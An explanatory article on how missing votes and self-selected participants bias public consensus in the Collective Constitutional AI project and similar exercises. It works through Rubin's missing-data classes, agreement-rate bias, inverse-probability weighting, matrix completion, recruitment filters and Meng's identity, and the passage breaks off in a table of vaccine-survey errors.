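# How missing votes and self-selected participants affect public consensus on AI rules

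## From public votes to rules for an AI system

An AI constitution is a written list of principles that a developer uses to train an AI model's behaviour. Developers mostly write these lists themselves, but some projects ask the public instead. Participants propose short statements, such as "The AI should tell the truth", and vote on each other's proposals. Software uses the resulting large table of votes to sort participants into groups with similar opinions, and the organisers keep the statements that all the groups tend to accept.

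Most of that table is empty. Someone who votes on forty of several hundred statements leaves the rest blank, and people who never heard of the exercise or chose not to join have no row. Whether the finished list reflects opinions that the public shares therefore depends partly on how people would have cast the missing votes.

### Values written down as rules

*Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) starts from a minimal definition by Joe Carlsmith, one of the main writers of the document behind Anthropic's Claude models. He defines an AI constitution as a description of the values and behaviour that a developer intends an AI system to have. By McMullan and Frazier's count, only Anthropic and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publish stand-alone documents of this kind that are used in training. OpenAI's Model Spec pairs each principle with sample prompts and examples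 of allowed and disallowed answers. Anthropic's document, introduced in *Claude's new constitution* (2026), is more of an essay and explains at length why the company wants Claude to behave in a given way.

Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, is one way to change a model's behavior using principles written in English. For each prompt in a set, a grader model picks which of two responses better fits a given principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." The developer uses these choices to train a preference model, which scores responses, and then trains the main model to produce responses that score well. Editing the principles changes the grader's choices and, through them, the finished model.

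Because the rules are in ordinary language, outsiders can read them and object to them, which a policy memo from Anthropic lists as an advantage of the method. Such rules also leave gaps that somebody's values have to fill, and Caputo (2026) asks whose values these are in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*. The paper compares a model that applies written principles with a judge, who faces the same problem when applying general rules to cases that no legislature foresaw.

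In 2023, the values guiding Claude were those of Anthropic's employees. The company acknowledged this in a blog post, *Collective Constitutional AI*, and said it was trying another approach because developers had an outsized role. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that experiments with public input into AI. CIP argued that the public needs a say in the behaviour of a technology that will shape how people work and communicate on a mass scale, and that written principles give the public something concrete to work with.

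Another argument appeals to fair procedure. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the research paper on the same project, takes it from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argued that the task is to find principles people widely consider fair, without first settling which moral theory is true. People who dislike some of the principles may still accept the list if they think the process was fair. The paper offers its own process as a candidate because every participant "has an equal ability to express their views and vote", so its argument depends heavily on the voting.

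### The vote matrix

The project ran on Polis, an open-source platform for online deliberation. Participants vote agree, disagree or pass on short statements, one at a time, and can add statements for others to vote on. The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, exports the votes as a log in which each entry lists the voter, statement, time and vote.

Rearranging the log with one row per participant and one column per statement gives a vote matrix. Each cell either holds a vote (agree, disagree or pass) or is empty (unseen). A pass means that the participant was unsure or declined to take a side.

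The six people and their votes in this toy example are invented. The statements are shortened versions of real ones from the project.

| | 1. Tell the truth | 2. Common good before individual rights | 3. Individual liberty before collective welfare | 4. Prioritise marginalised communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | agree | agree | disagree | |
| Ben | agree | agree | | agree |
| Cara | | agree | disagree | agree |
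| Dan | agree | agree | pass | |
| Eve | agree | disagree | agree | |
| Finn | agree | disagree | | |

Seventeen of the 24 cells contain a vote, so the observation rate (the share of cells with a vote) is 71%. An opinion group is a set of participants whom an algorithm puts together because they voted alike. The votes on statements 2 and 3 suggest two such groups, with Ana, Ben, Cara and Dan in one and Eve and Finn in the other.

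By simple majority, statement 2 does well, with four votes out of six. But all four come from the larger group, and both members of the smaller one disagree. Bridging is the practice of preferring statements that people accept even though they otherwise disagree with each other. A bridging rule drops statement 2 and keeps statement 1, which everyone who voted on it accepts, in both groups. (Polis's own bridging score, group-aware consensus, multiplies the groups' estimated agreement rates together, so that one hostile group drags the whole score down.)

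Statement 4 is harder to judge. Like statement 1, it has received only agree votes, but neither Eve nor Finn has voted on it. The matrix doesn't show whether it is common ground or as divisive as statement 2, so any score for it needs an assumption about how the smaller group would vote.

Missing votes can also move people between groups. Suppose Finn had left before reaching statement 2. His only vote would be an agree on statement 1, which he shares with everybody, so nothing would link him to Eve in particular. An algorithm could easily put him with the majority. Eve would then look like a lone dissenter, and 80% of the votes on statement 2 would favour it, even though nobody's opinion had changed.

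### The Collective Constitutional AI project

Anthropic and CIP collected the real votes in 2023. The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography, after screening out people with no familiarity with generative AI. Participants read on a web page that they would help pick rules for a chatbot and that researchers would use the results to train one.

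Before the first participants arrived, the organisers added 21 seed statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's in-house constitution. They did this because people in pilots without examples had been confused and had proposed off-topic statements. Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer than 30, before they could add their own, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. After 40 votes they could stop or keep voting.

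The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. CIP moderated the statements against criteria fixed in advance, removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant statements, and demands that this kind of training could not meet. It removed "The AI should report illegal activity" for the last reason, because adding a principle does not give a chatbot a way to report anything. Anthropic conceded that some of these decisions were subjective. After moderation, 275 statements remained, about a quarter of those submitted.

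Polis's standard method found two opinion groups that agreed on most things. They disagreed on a pair of statements about the common good and individual liberty, much like statements 2 and 3 in the toy matrix, and neither made the list. Other statements, including a proposal that the AI should be an ordained minister, were left out because hardly anyone liked them.

The votes alone could not determine how far down the consensus ranking to go. Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's in-house constitution and took statements from the top of the ranking until they also had 95 ideas. They did this because a list of similar length and density was less likely to disrupt a training process they had not modified. They merged near-duplicates by hand and reworded each statement as an instruction. For instance, they combined three statements against racism and discrimination into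 one principle.

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists the 75 resulting principles beside the company's own 58. The two lists share roughly half their concepts. The public list puts more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more of its principles promote good behaviour than forbid bad behaviour. Anthropic trained a small experimental model on the public list, and it showed less social bias on one benchmark than a matching model trained on the company's list.

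Huang and colleagues reproduce a Polis chart with 708 people in one group and 386 in the other. That makes 1,094, which is 92 more than the 1,002 participants reported in the text. The totals differ because the chart shows the raw data, from before the team removed invalid participants and comments, according to the caption on Anthropic's version. Both publications also give an average of 34 votes per person, although 38,252 votes from 1,002 people is about 38 each. Dividing by 1,094 gives just under 35, so the printed average may also come from the uncleaned headcount.

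### How much of the matrix was full

The observation rate is the number of votes divided by the number of cells:

observation rate = votes ÷ (participants × statements)

The 1,002 participants cast 38,252 votes. That is about 14% of the possible votes on the 275 statements that survived moderation (38,252 ÷ (1,002 × 275)), or about 3.4% if all 1,127 submissions are counted (38,252 ÷ (1,002 × 1,127)).

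The higher figure, 14%, is more useful for judging the consensus list because only those 275 statements could get onto it. The lower figure exaggerates the loss of information, since many of the discarded submissions repeated one another. Even 14% may be slightly too high. If the total includes votes on statements that CIP later removed, the true rate for the 275 is lower, and using the uncleaned headcount of 1,094 gives just under 13%. Either way, about six in seven cells were empty.

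An average statement received about 139 votes, a reasonable number for estimating what the whole sample thinks. But bridging needs a separate estimate for each group. If the smaller group made up 35% of the voters, as in the raw data, and voted as often as everyone else, the estimate of its view on a typical statement is based on about 49 votes.

Comparisons between individuals rest on even less data. Two participants who each voted on a random 14% of the 275 statements would have only about five in common (275 × 0.139 × 0.139). An analyst judging whether they think alike would have only those shared statements and any patterns in other participants' votes showing which opinions go together. Real votes are also spread unevenly, partly because the seed statements were open from the start and others were added much later.

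### Public input in 2025 and 2026

Most better-known exercises since then have not used open voting on participants' statements. The largest direct successor at a leading developer is OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four responses to each. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec and adopted some changes where they differed. These data were also sparse, at least if the pool of prompts was much larger than 20. But OpenAI chose the prompts and did not use an algorithm to find statements that rival groups both accept.

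In that study, participants ranked the responses, then rated six ready-made criteria and could write in their own. OpenAI notes in a follow-up post that other participants never saw the written-in criteria, so each was rated only by the person who wrote it. In a vote matrix, each of these criteria would be a column with one filled cell, which is an extreme case of sparsity.

The developers of the Swiss language model Apertus first drafted a charter of 11 articles themselves, then surveyed Swiss residents on whether they agreed with the principles (*Apertus*, 2025). For *Beyond Preferences* (2026), researchers asked 101 people to judge constitutions that algorithms had generated. Fifty of them saw only six principles each, three from each of two constitutions. This also left many votes missing, but the researchers drew the principles at random, so the gaps were unrelated to participants' views.

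Other projects collected no votes on rules. For a study published in March 2026 and listed on Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, nearly 81,000 Claude users answered an invitation to say what they wanted and feared from AI. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, published in May, describes talks with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 people divide a budget among AI safety priorities. In one version of the task, an AI agent interviewed each person and then argued on that person's behalf.

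The Polis approach is still used in an open-source tool for writing constitutions, collect-intel's *OSCCAI Simulation*, but with simulated participants. Smaller exercises with real participants may exist. Among the projects above, the 2023 vote is still the only one in which members of the public voted on each other's statements and a developer trained a model on the result.

### Where the votes go missing

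Votes go missing at three points in the process of producing a list of rules: when people decide whether to join, when the platform selects what to show them, and when they decide what to answer.

Each person who never joins is a whole row missing from the vote matrix. In the 2023 project, these were the adults PureSpectrum couldn't reach, those who failed the screening, and those who ignored the invitation. The matrix contains no data on any of them, so analyzing it can't reveal what is missing. That requires outside information, such as census figures, which help only with the traits a census records.

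The statements a participant sees depend partly on timing, since a statement submitted in the last hour cannot reach people who finished on the first day. They also depend on routing, the rule by which the platform chooses the next statement to show. Anthropic gave routing as one reason for merging duplicates, because some participants had probably proposed an idea without seeing a similar one already in the pool. Organisers have more control over routing than over anything else, because they choose the rule and can record what it did.

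A participant can read a statement and pass, or close the page without voting. Finishing required 40 votes and the average was 38, so some people must have cast fewer than 40. Early participants may have run out of statements, and others may have quit. Those who chose to continue past 40 supplied a larger share of the data than their share of participants.

The log records when a participant passes on a statement, but not when they leave without responding. In their chart of the two groups, Huang and colleagues use white for everyone who "didn't see/vote on the statement", and they had little choice because the log contains only votes. A blank may have no connection with a participant's opinion if the platform never showed them the statement, but their opinion is the reason for the blank if they read the statement, disliked it and left.

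## When a missing vote depends on the opinion behind it

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin sorted missing data into three classes by why the values are missing, and statisticians still use these classes.

### Rubin's three classes

Votes are missing completely at random (MCAR) if their absence has nothing to do with any opinion. An example would be a server fault that deleted every tenth vote, whoever cast it. The remaining votes would be a smaller sample of the same opinions.

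Votes are missing at random (MAR) if their absence depends only on information the platform recorded. The name is confusing because these gaps can follow a clear pattern. For example, people who vote against "common good before individual rights" might often skip the next statement, about prioritising marginalised communities. Suppose that, among people who voted the same way on the first statement, those who skip the second have the same mix of opinions about it as those who answer. An analyst can then use the recorded votes to correct for the skipping.

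Votes are missing not at random (MNAR) if their absence depends on the unrecorded opinion, even after accounting for the recorded information. For example, a participant might read the statement about marginalised communities, disagree with it, and close the page to avoid recording that disagreement.

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, write the classes as conditions on a probability. For one participant's row, and leaving out background information such as age, they are:

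- MCAR: P(pattern of blanks | recorded votes, missing votes) = P(pattern of blanks)
- MAR: P(pattern of blanks | recorded votes, missing votes) = P(pattern of blanks | recorded votes)
- MNAR: the probability still depends on the missing votes

Under MAR, an analyst who fits a suitable model to all the recorded data by maximum likelihood doesn't need to model why votes are missing. Raw percentages can still be biased, however. In the example, opponents of the common-good statement are underrepresented among those who vote on the next statement, so the raw agreement rate for the next statement will be biased unless the analyst adjusts it.

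### The bias in an agreement rate

Take one statement and call its true agreement rate p. Let a be the chance that a participant who agrees casts a vote, and b the chance that anyone else does (someone who would disagree or pass). The share of agree votes among the recorded votes is then, on average:

observed agreement = p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose 1,000 people take part and 40% of them agree with a statement. If 30% of those who agree vote, but only 10% of the others do, the platform records 120 agree votes from 400 people and 60 other votes from 600. Observed agreement is 120 out of 180, or 67%, so a minority opinion looks like a majority.

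Subtracting p from the observed rate gives the bias:

bias = p × (1 − p) × (a − b) ÷ overall response rate

Here that is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2 ÷ 0.18, or about 27 percentage points. Because the response rate is in the denominator, the same gap between a and b produces a larger error when few people vote. If the two groups answered 90% and 70% of the time, the gap would still be 20 points, but observed agreement would be 46%, only 6 points too high.

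Such errors can change the order of a consensus list. If the 40% statement had the same problem in both of two groups, its group-aware consensus score would be 0.44 (0.67 × 0.67) based on the raw shares, instead of 0.16 (0.40 × 0.40) based on actual support. It would then rank above a statement that 60% of each group supports, which would score 0.36 if supporters and opponents answered it equally often.

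Recruiting more people narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct the bias. With 180 votes, the 95% margin of error around the 67% is about 7 points either way. With 100,000 participants and 18,000 votes, it shrinks to 0.7 points, but the estimate is still centred on 67%.

### Two explanations for the same votes

The organisers see 120 agree votes, 60 other votes and 820 blanks. They would expect the same counts if 67% of participants agreed and everyone had the same 18% chance of voting, because about 120 of the 667 people who agree would vote, and about 60 of the other 333. Votes are missing completely at random (MCAR) in this explanation and missing not at random (MNAR) in the original one, but both predict the same table.

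Molenberghs and colleagues proved that this happens in general. They split any MNAR model fitted to the data into two parts. The first describes the recorded answers and the pattern of blanks. The second describes what the missing answers are likely to be, given the recorded ones, and the recorded data provide no direct evidence about it. They then replace the second part with the version that MAR implies. The new model fits the recorded data exactly as well, but its predictions for the missing answers are generally different.

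A statistical test can favour MNAR over MAR, but only within a family of models that the analyst has assumed and the data cannot fully confirm. Hennig (2021), in *Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations*, includes this limitation among the cases where observed data cannot settle a question that looks well defined.

According to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018), a standard test can refute MCAR. Rubin's version of MAR is untestable, but data can refute a stricter version, in which the blanks depend only on variables that are complete for everyone. On a voting platform, an analyst could take people of the same age and gender who voted on statement 12, and compare those who also voted on statement 7 with those who left it blank. If the two groups voted differently on statement 12, the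 stricter version is false. If they voted alike, it could still be false, since their opinion of statement 7 may have led some people to leave it blank.

### Bounds that need no assumption

An analyst can work out the lowest and highest possible levels of true agreement without assuming anything about the blanks. In the example, 12% of all participants voted agree, 6% cast another vote and 82% left a blank. True agreement is therefore between 12%, if none of those who left a blank agree, and 94% (12% + 82%), if all of them do.

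The gap between these bounds always equals the share of missing votes. With 100,000 participants, 12,000 agree votes, 6,000 other votes and 82,000 blanks would again give bounds of 12% and 94%. Only a higher response rate narrows the gap. The bounds also cover only people who joined, so they don't account for any bias from recruitment.

These bounds are very wide for a project as sparse as Collective Constitutional AI. Even if every vote on an average statement had been an agree vote, the lower bound on support would be 14%. Without assumptions about the missing votes, we can show that most participants support a statement only if more than half of them vote for it.

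The extremes are implausible, since they require everyone who left a blank to have the same opinion. A more useful calculation asks how different the response rates would have to be to overturn a result. The bias formula becomes simpler in terms of odds (agree votes divided by other votes):

observed odds = true odds × (a ÷ b)

With 67% observed agreement, the observed odds are 2. Dividing by different values of a ÷ b gives the true agreement rate in each case:

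| How likely people who agree are to vote, compared with others | True agreement if observed agreement is 67% |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 80% |
| Equally likely | 67% |
| Twice as likely | 50% |
| Three times as likely | 40% |
| Five times as likely | 29% |

The majority disappears if people who agree are at least twice as likely to vote as people who don't. Recorded votes cannot show whether a twofold difference is realistic. Finding out requires collecting opinions that people would not normally have volunteered.

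### The online-radio study

*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2007) did this with music ratings. LaunchCast, Yahoo!'s online radio service, let listeners rate the current song on a five-point scale and used the ratings to choose later songs. US listeners could join the study through a link in the player for three weeks in August and September 2006, and 35,786 contributed data. Most of the analysis covers 5,400 participants who had already rated at least 10 of the study's songs.

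Each participant rated ten songs drawn at random from a fixed set of 1,000 and could listen to a 30-second clip of each. Marlin and colleagues compared these ratings with those the same people had given songs from that set during normal use of the service. Ratings of four and five were many times rarer for the randomly assigned songs.

In about 1,700 cases, a listener had rated the same song both in the survey and outside it, and the two ratings agreed well. The difference therefore came mostly from which songs the listeners had rated, rather than from people rating differently in a survey.

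The study also asked how often people rate a song, depending on what they think of it:

| Opinion of the song | Say they rate such songs "very often" | Say they "never" do |
|---|---|---|
| Love | 94% | 0.1% |
| Like | 73% | 0.1% |
| Neutral | 37% | 2% |
| Don't like | 64% | 5% |
| Hate | 78% | 7% |

People who feel strongly about a song, whether they like or dislike it, report rating more often than people who are indifferent. Sixty-five percent of respondents said their preferences affect whether they rate a song.

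The researchers also used the random ratings to estimate how likely a rating of each value was to be recorded. For 400 participants they had set aside, they divided the share of listener–song pairs with a recorded rating of each value by the share of random songs that received that value. The estimated chance was 1.4% for a one, 1.1% for a two, 2.7% for a three, 6.3% for a four and 22.5% for a five, which made a five about 16 times as likely to be recorded as a one.

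That gap is far larger than the survey answers suggest, probably because LaunchCast played songs to suit each listener, so people seldom heard songs they would hate. The 16-fold figure therefore reflects both the service's choice of songs and the listener's choice to rate them. The gap could be much smaller on a voting platform that doesn't pick statements to please each participant. But even a gap one-eighth as large would be twofold, which is enough to remove the majority in the table above.

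Marlin and colleagues then tested whether accounting for why ratings are missing improves predictions. They trained two models on about 218,000 self-chosen ratings from 10,000 listeners and tested both on 50,000 ratings of randomly assigned songs. The first model grouped listeners with similar tastes into clusters and did not account for why ratings were missing. Its average error was 1.21 points on the five-point scale, and adding more clusters made it slightly worse because the model then fit the self-chosen ratings more closely. The second model also included the chance of a rating being recorded at each of the five points on the scale. Its average error was 0.71, over 40% lower.

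Most of this gain depended on about 4,000 random ratings, ten from each of 400 people, which supplied information that the much larger set of self-chosen ratings lacked. When the researchers had the model learn the five chances as well, with the earlier estimates only as a starting assumption, it still beat the model that ignored missingness, but by much less. It tended to reach a solution in which almost every missing rating was a two.

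The study is limited by its use of volunteers, although the songs were chosen at random. The authors also note that the difference between the two sets of ratings doesn't by itself prove that the data are MNAR, because a richer model of people's tastes might explain it even if the data were MAR. They therefore base their argument on both the ratings and the survey answers.

### Weighting votes by the chance of a response

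*Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022) states that, as a general rule, nobody can recover the quantities of interest from observed MNAR data without assumptions. Every remedy therefore adds an assumption, and the remedies differ mainly in which assumption they add.

The most widely used method is inverse-probability weighting. The analyst estimates how likely each recorded vote was to be recorded, weights it by one divided by that probability, and computes the agreement rate from the weighted votes. In the running example, each agree vote had a 30% chance of being recorded, so it counts 3.33 times, and the 120 agree votes count as 400 people. Each of the 60 other votes had a 10% chance, so it counts ten times, and together they count as 600 people. The weighted agreement rate is the correct 40%.

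This works only because the example supplies the 30% and the 10%. Organisers of a real project don't know either figure, so they estimate response rates from recorded information such as age. Suppose 500 younger participants answer half the time and 80% of them agree, while 500 older ones answer a tenth of the time and 20% of them agree. The platform records 210 agree votes out of 300, or 70%. Weighting younger people's votes by 2 and older people's by 10 gives the true figure of 50%. But this correction requires MAR, which here means that within each age group, people who vote have the same opinions as people who don't.

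The same weights can help fill in a whole table. Matrix completion estimates every empty cell from the filled ones, usually by assuming that a few underlying traits explain most of the answers. An algorithm normally looks for predictions with a small total squared error on the recorded cells. The weighted version divides each squared error by the cell's chance of being recorded, so answers that were less likely to be recorded count for more. Polis uses a simpler form of imputation than matrix completion before it forms opinion groups.

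Sparse data make the weights unstable. A vote with an estimated 1% chance of being recorded counts 100 times, but if the true chance is 2% it should count only 50 times. In *Noisy Matrix Completion under Informative Missingness*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested weighting on simulated tables that were 15% or 35% full. With plenty of data, weighting did slightly better than a standard method that ignores missingness, but otherwise it did no better. An analyst can cap the largest weights, but the capped weights then no longer match the estimated chances.

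Weighting also requires positivity, which means that every cell had some chance of containing a vote. A participant who finished before a statement entered the pool had zero chance of voting on it, so the weight, which is one divided by that chance, is undefined. If everyone who finished early missed the statement this way, there are no early votes on it to scale up, and giving more weight to late participants helps only if early and late participants think alike. A routing rule that never shows some statements to some people causes the same problem.

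Standard methods also assume that each cell is filled or left empty independently of the others. A participant who closes the page leaves every later statement blank, which breaks this assumption.

### Modelling the votes and the blanks together

Another approach is to use one model for both what people think and when they stay silent. *Learning from missing data with the Latent Block Model* (Frisch, Leger and Grandvalet, 2020) applies this approach to 1,256 ballots from 2018 in the French National Assembly. Of the possible votes by its 577 members, 85% were missing, close to the 86% in the Anthropic and CIP project.

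A latent block model sorts the rows and columns of a table into classes at the same time. Here it puts members into classes and ballots into classes, and each pairing of the two has its own probability of a yes vote. Frisch and colleagues added an equation for whether a vote is recorded:

log-odds of a recorded vote = overall level + member's tendency to vote + ballot's tendency to attract votes ± opinion effects

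The model has two opinion effects, one for the member and one for the ballot. It adds them if the member would vote yes and subtracts them if the member would vote no. Without these effects, votes are missing at random (MAR) by the paper's definition, because the only remaining difference is that some members and ballots have more votes than others. If the member and ballot tendencies are also removed, votes are missing completely at random (MCAR).

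The researchers fitted MAR and MNAR versions of the model and compared them using a criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra classes. The MNAR version scored better, with 14 classes of members and 14 of ballots, compared with 19 and 23 in the best MAR version. The assumption about missing votes therefore changed how many groups the researchers found in the same voting record.

The MNAR results make political sense. The classes largely followed party lines, and opposition members were more likely to turn up when they supported the text. The paper attributes this to the opposition being outnumbered and having to be diligent to get its own amendments passed. But the criterion compared only two kinds of model, and by the theorem of Molenberghs and colleagues, some other MAR model would fit the recorded votes exactly as well as the preferred one.

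Frisch and colleagues also simulated tables with known classes, each with 100 rows, 100 columns and about 35% of the cells missing. As they strengthened the link between opinions and missing votes, the MNAR version's error hardly changed, while the MAR version eventually did little better than assigning classes at random. The MNAR version had an advantage because they generated the data from its model. But the simulation shows that missing votes can ruin a grouping even when about two-thirds of the table is full.

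They counted abstentions, about 4% of the votes cast, as missing, which would not suit Polis data. The nearest equivalent on Polis is a pass, which shows that the participant saw the statement. Treating a pass as missing would discard that information.

Giampino, Canale and Nipoti (2024), in *A Bayesian Model for Co-clustering Ordinal Data with Informative Missing Entries*, also group people and items into classes at the same time. Their model gives each person-item pair two hidden scores, one that determines the answer and one that determines whether it is recorded. Both scores depend on the person's class and the item's class. The method estimates the number of classes from the data. In simulations with 5% or 15% of the answers missing, it recovered the true classes better than an existing software package, whether the blanks were random or fell only on "no" votes.

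Their real examples are much more complete than a public vote matrix. In a record of 100 US senators and 35 votes, only 3.4% of the entries were missing. They say that the method scales poorly to large tables and is somewhat sensitive to its settings, and that a different approach may be needed when a lot of data are missing.

In their analysis of film ratings, the model found six clusters of viewers, some of which had similar ratings but left different shares of the films unrated. Clustering this way is useful for describing customers, but on a voting platform it could put two people who agree on everything into separate opinion groups because one of them stopped voting early. A bridging score would then treat agreement between people who cast many votes and people who cast few as agreement across a political divide.

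### Matrix completion in 2026

Two papers from autumn 2026 try to avoid weighting. Chen and colleagues describe each person and each item with a short list of hidden traits, and let some of the same traits affect both the rating and whether it is recorded. For example, liking horror could affect both how someone rates a horror film and whether they watch it. The method can therefore learn about people's tastes from which ratings are missing. In their simulations, it helped most when ratings and blanks shared many traits, and made no difference when they shared none.

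They also tested it on MovieLens 100K, a public set of film ratings. After they removed films with fewer than ten ratings, it had 943 users, 1,152 films and about 9% of the cells filled, which is even sparser than the constitution project's data. Their method's typical prediction error was more than 0.02 points lower than that of every alternative on a five-point scale, a difference they call substantial for a dataset of that size. Inverse-probability weighting did worse than the standard method that ignores missingness.

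The researchers tested the algorithm on ratings that people had chosen to give, which were hidden from it. The test shows that the method predicts volunteered ratings better, but not how well it predicts ratings that people never gave. The radio study avoided this problem by testing on randomly assigned songs. The theory behind the method also assumes that every cell had some chance of being filled, and that the part of a rating the hidden traits don't explain is unrelated to whether the rating is missing. The second assumption fails if someone with typical views for their group unexpectedly dislikes one statement and leaves because of it.

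Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Nearest Neighbors*, do without positivity and independence. Applied to voting, their method would estimate how Eve, from the toy matrix, would vote on a statement she hasn't answered, in these steps:

1. Find a set of people who voted on that statement, and a set of other statements on which Eve and all of those people voted.
2. Smooth out the noise in this fully observed block of votes, keeping only its main patterns.
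3. Find the weighted combination of those people's votes that best matches Eve's votes on the shared statements.
4. Apply the same weights to their votes on the missing statement.

A combination of these people has to resemble Eve, but no single person has to. It also doesn't matter if Eve had no chance of seeing the statement. In simulations without noise, the method stayed accurate when a value's chance of being recorded depended on the value itself, while two established methods with standard corrections had considerably larger errors. When some cells had no chance of being filled, the method still had the lowest average error, but its accuracy varied more from run to run.

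In exchange, the method relies on assumptions about the opinions. A few hidden traits must explain the general pattern of votes. The people and statements in the block must cover all the traits that matter for Eve and for the missing statement. The blanks must also be unrelated to whatever the traits don't explain, a condition that Agarwal and colleagues say nobody can test.

A sparse vote matrix may not contain a large enough block. If the blanks in the 2023 project had fallen at random, any two people who voted on the missing statement would, on average, both have voted on only about 0.7 of a typical participant's 38 statements (38 × 0.139 × 0.139). A search could find combinations with more overlap than average, and early statements that many people saw would help.

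Organisers could also create such a block on purpose. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a film service that has some very active reviewers and asks new users to rate a set of well-known films. A voting platform could ask everyone to vote on the same short set of statements and recruit a small panel to vote on every statement. In the 2023 project, which had 275 statements, each panel member would have had to cast about seven times as many votes as the average participant.

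## Who takes part

The vote matrix would have no rows for people who never joined, even if every participant voted on every statement. How much their absence changes the rules depends on how the organisers recruit and whether people who join think differently from people who don't.

### Links, panels and random samples

The simplest way to recruit is to share a link. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analyses 119 Polis conversations and points out that the organiser effectively decides who hears about each one. The largest had over 33,000 participants, but it belonged to Aufstehen, a German left-wing movement that was asking early supporters what it should stand for. Its opinion groups are therefore divisions among sympathisers and are weak evidence about the German public. The headcount is also uncertain, because Polis usually recognises people by a browser cookie, so someone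 who clears their cookies can be counted twice.

A second option is an opt-in panel, whose members have signed up with a survey company. The organisers set quotas, such as half the places for women, and admit volunteers until each quota is full. Collective Constitutional AI recruited its participants this way. Quotas control how many women take part, but not which women volunteer.

With random selection, researchers choose whom to invite. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023) used respondents from a panel that Pew recruits by drawing residential addresses at random, which gives nearly every US adult a chance of selection. People can still refuse, so random selection reduces self-selection but doesn't eliminate it.

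### The familiarity filter

Collective Constitutional AI set quotas on age, gender, income and geography, but not on race, because the survey company's demographic tools didn't cover it.

Candidates had to pass two screening questions. One asked which topics they had discussed with friends or family in the last month, and the other what kinds of news articles they had read in the last four months. Both questions listed generative AI among unrelated options such as TikTok, food and music, and only people who picked generative AI both times could take part. Huang and colleagues added the filter because pilots without it had produced more spam and other data problems, even though the team had tried other ways of explaining the topic.

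The researchers assumed the filter would not bias the sample too much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But that figure, from a Pew survey, includes people who had heard only "a little" about it, and just 18% had heard a lot. The filter was stricter because it required recent reading and a recent conversation about AI. Awareness probably grew before the project recruited later that year, but the share of adults who could pass may still have been well below 58%.

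Awareness also rose steeply with education. The table shows who would remain if a filter removed everyone who had not heard of ChatGPT. It combines Pew's figures with the census estimates in Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*.

| Education | Share of US adults | Had heard of ChatGPT | Share of adults after the filter |
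|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 39% | 41% | 29% |
| Some college | 30% | 59% | 32% |
| Bachelor's degree | 19% | 71% | 24% |
| Postgraduate degree | 11% | 79% | 16% |

People with at least a bachelor's degree would make up about 40% of those admitted, compared with 30% of the population. The income quota would partly offset this, since income and education are correlated, but the project had no quota on education.

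Whether this matters depends on how the excluded people would have voted:

error = share excluded × (support among people admitted − support among people excluded)

If support differs by 10 points between the people the filter admits and those it excludes, the error is about 4 points when the filter excludes 42% of adults and 7.5 points when it excludes 75%. Nobody has measured this difference. Pew didn't ask about rules for AI, and the project collected no votes from the people it turned away. Organisers could measure it cheaply by explaining the topic to a few hundred screened-out people and asking them to vote on the shortlisted statements.

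Huang and colleagues also chose not to break the votes down by demographic group. They cited privacy and did not want to claim that their participants spoke for particular groups.

### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact expression for the error in a sample average, whether or not the sample is random:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

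For an agreement rate, count each person's opinion as 1 if they agree and 0 otherwise. The three terms are then:

- **ρ** is the correlation, across the whole population, between joining the sample and agreeing. It is positive if people who agree are more likely to join, and zero if joining has nothing to do with opinion.
- **f** is the share of the population in the sample. The middle term shrinks to zero as f approaches 100%.
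- **σ** is the spread (standard deviation) of opinion. It is zero if everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.5 if opinion is evenly split.

The error equals the covariance between joining and agreeing, divided by f. That covariance is ρ times σ times the standard deviation of joining, which is √(f × (1 − f)). Dividing by f gives Meng's formula. The bias formula for a single statement in the previous section expresses the same relationship in terms of response rates. Meng's version requires no assumption about why people join, but it does assume that they report their opinions accurately.

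In a random sample, chance alone typically produces a ρ of around 1 ÷ √N, where N is the size of the population. For 255 million US adults, that is about 0.00006. With 1,002 participants, the middle term is about 504, so the typical error on an evenly split question is 1.6 points. If self-selection raised ρ to just 0.0002, the error would be 5 points.

The problem remains even in very large samples. Using survey data from the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for stated intention to vote for Donald Trump. With a sample of 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, the error would be about 2.5 percentage points (0.005 × √99 × 0.5). A random sample of about 400 people would be just as accurate.

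### The vaccine surveys

Calculating ρ requires the true population average, which organisers of an opinion survey almost never have. Vaccination is an exception because health authorities count doses. Bradley and colleagues compared three online surveys of US adults with official records of how many had received a first COVID-19 dose:

| Survey | Responses | How it reached people | Error by mid-May 2021 |
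|---|---|---|---|
| Axios–Ipsos | About 1,000 per wave | Panel recruited from random postal addresses | 4.2 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 per wave | Texts and emails to randomly chosen households | 14 points |
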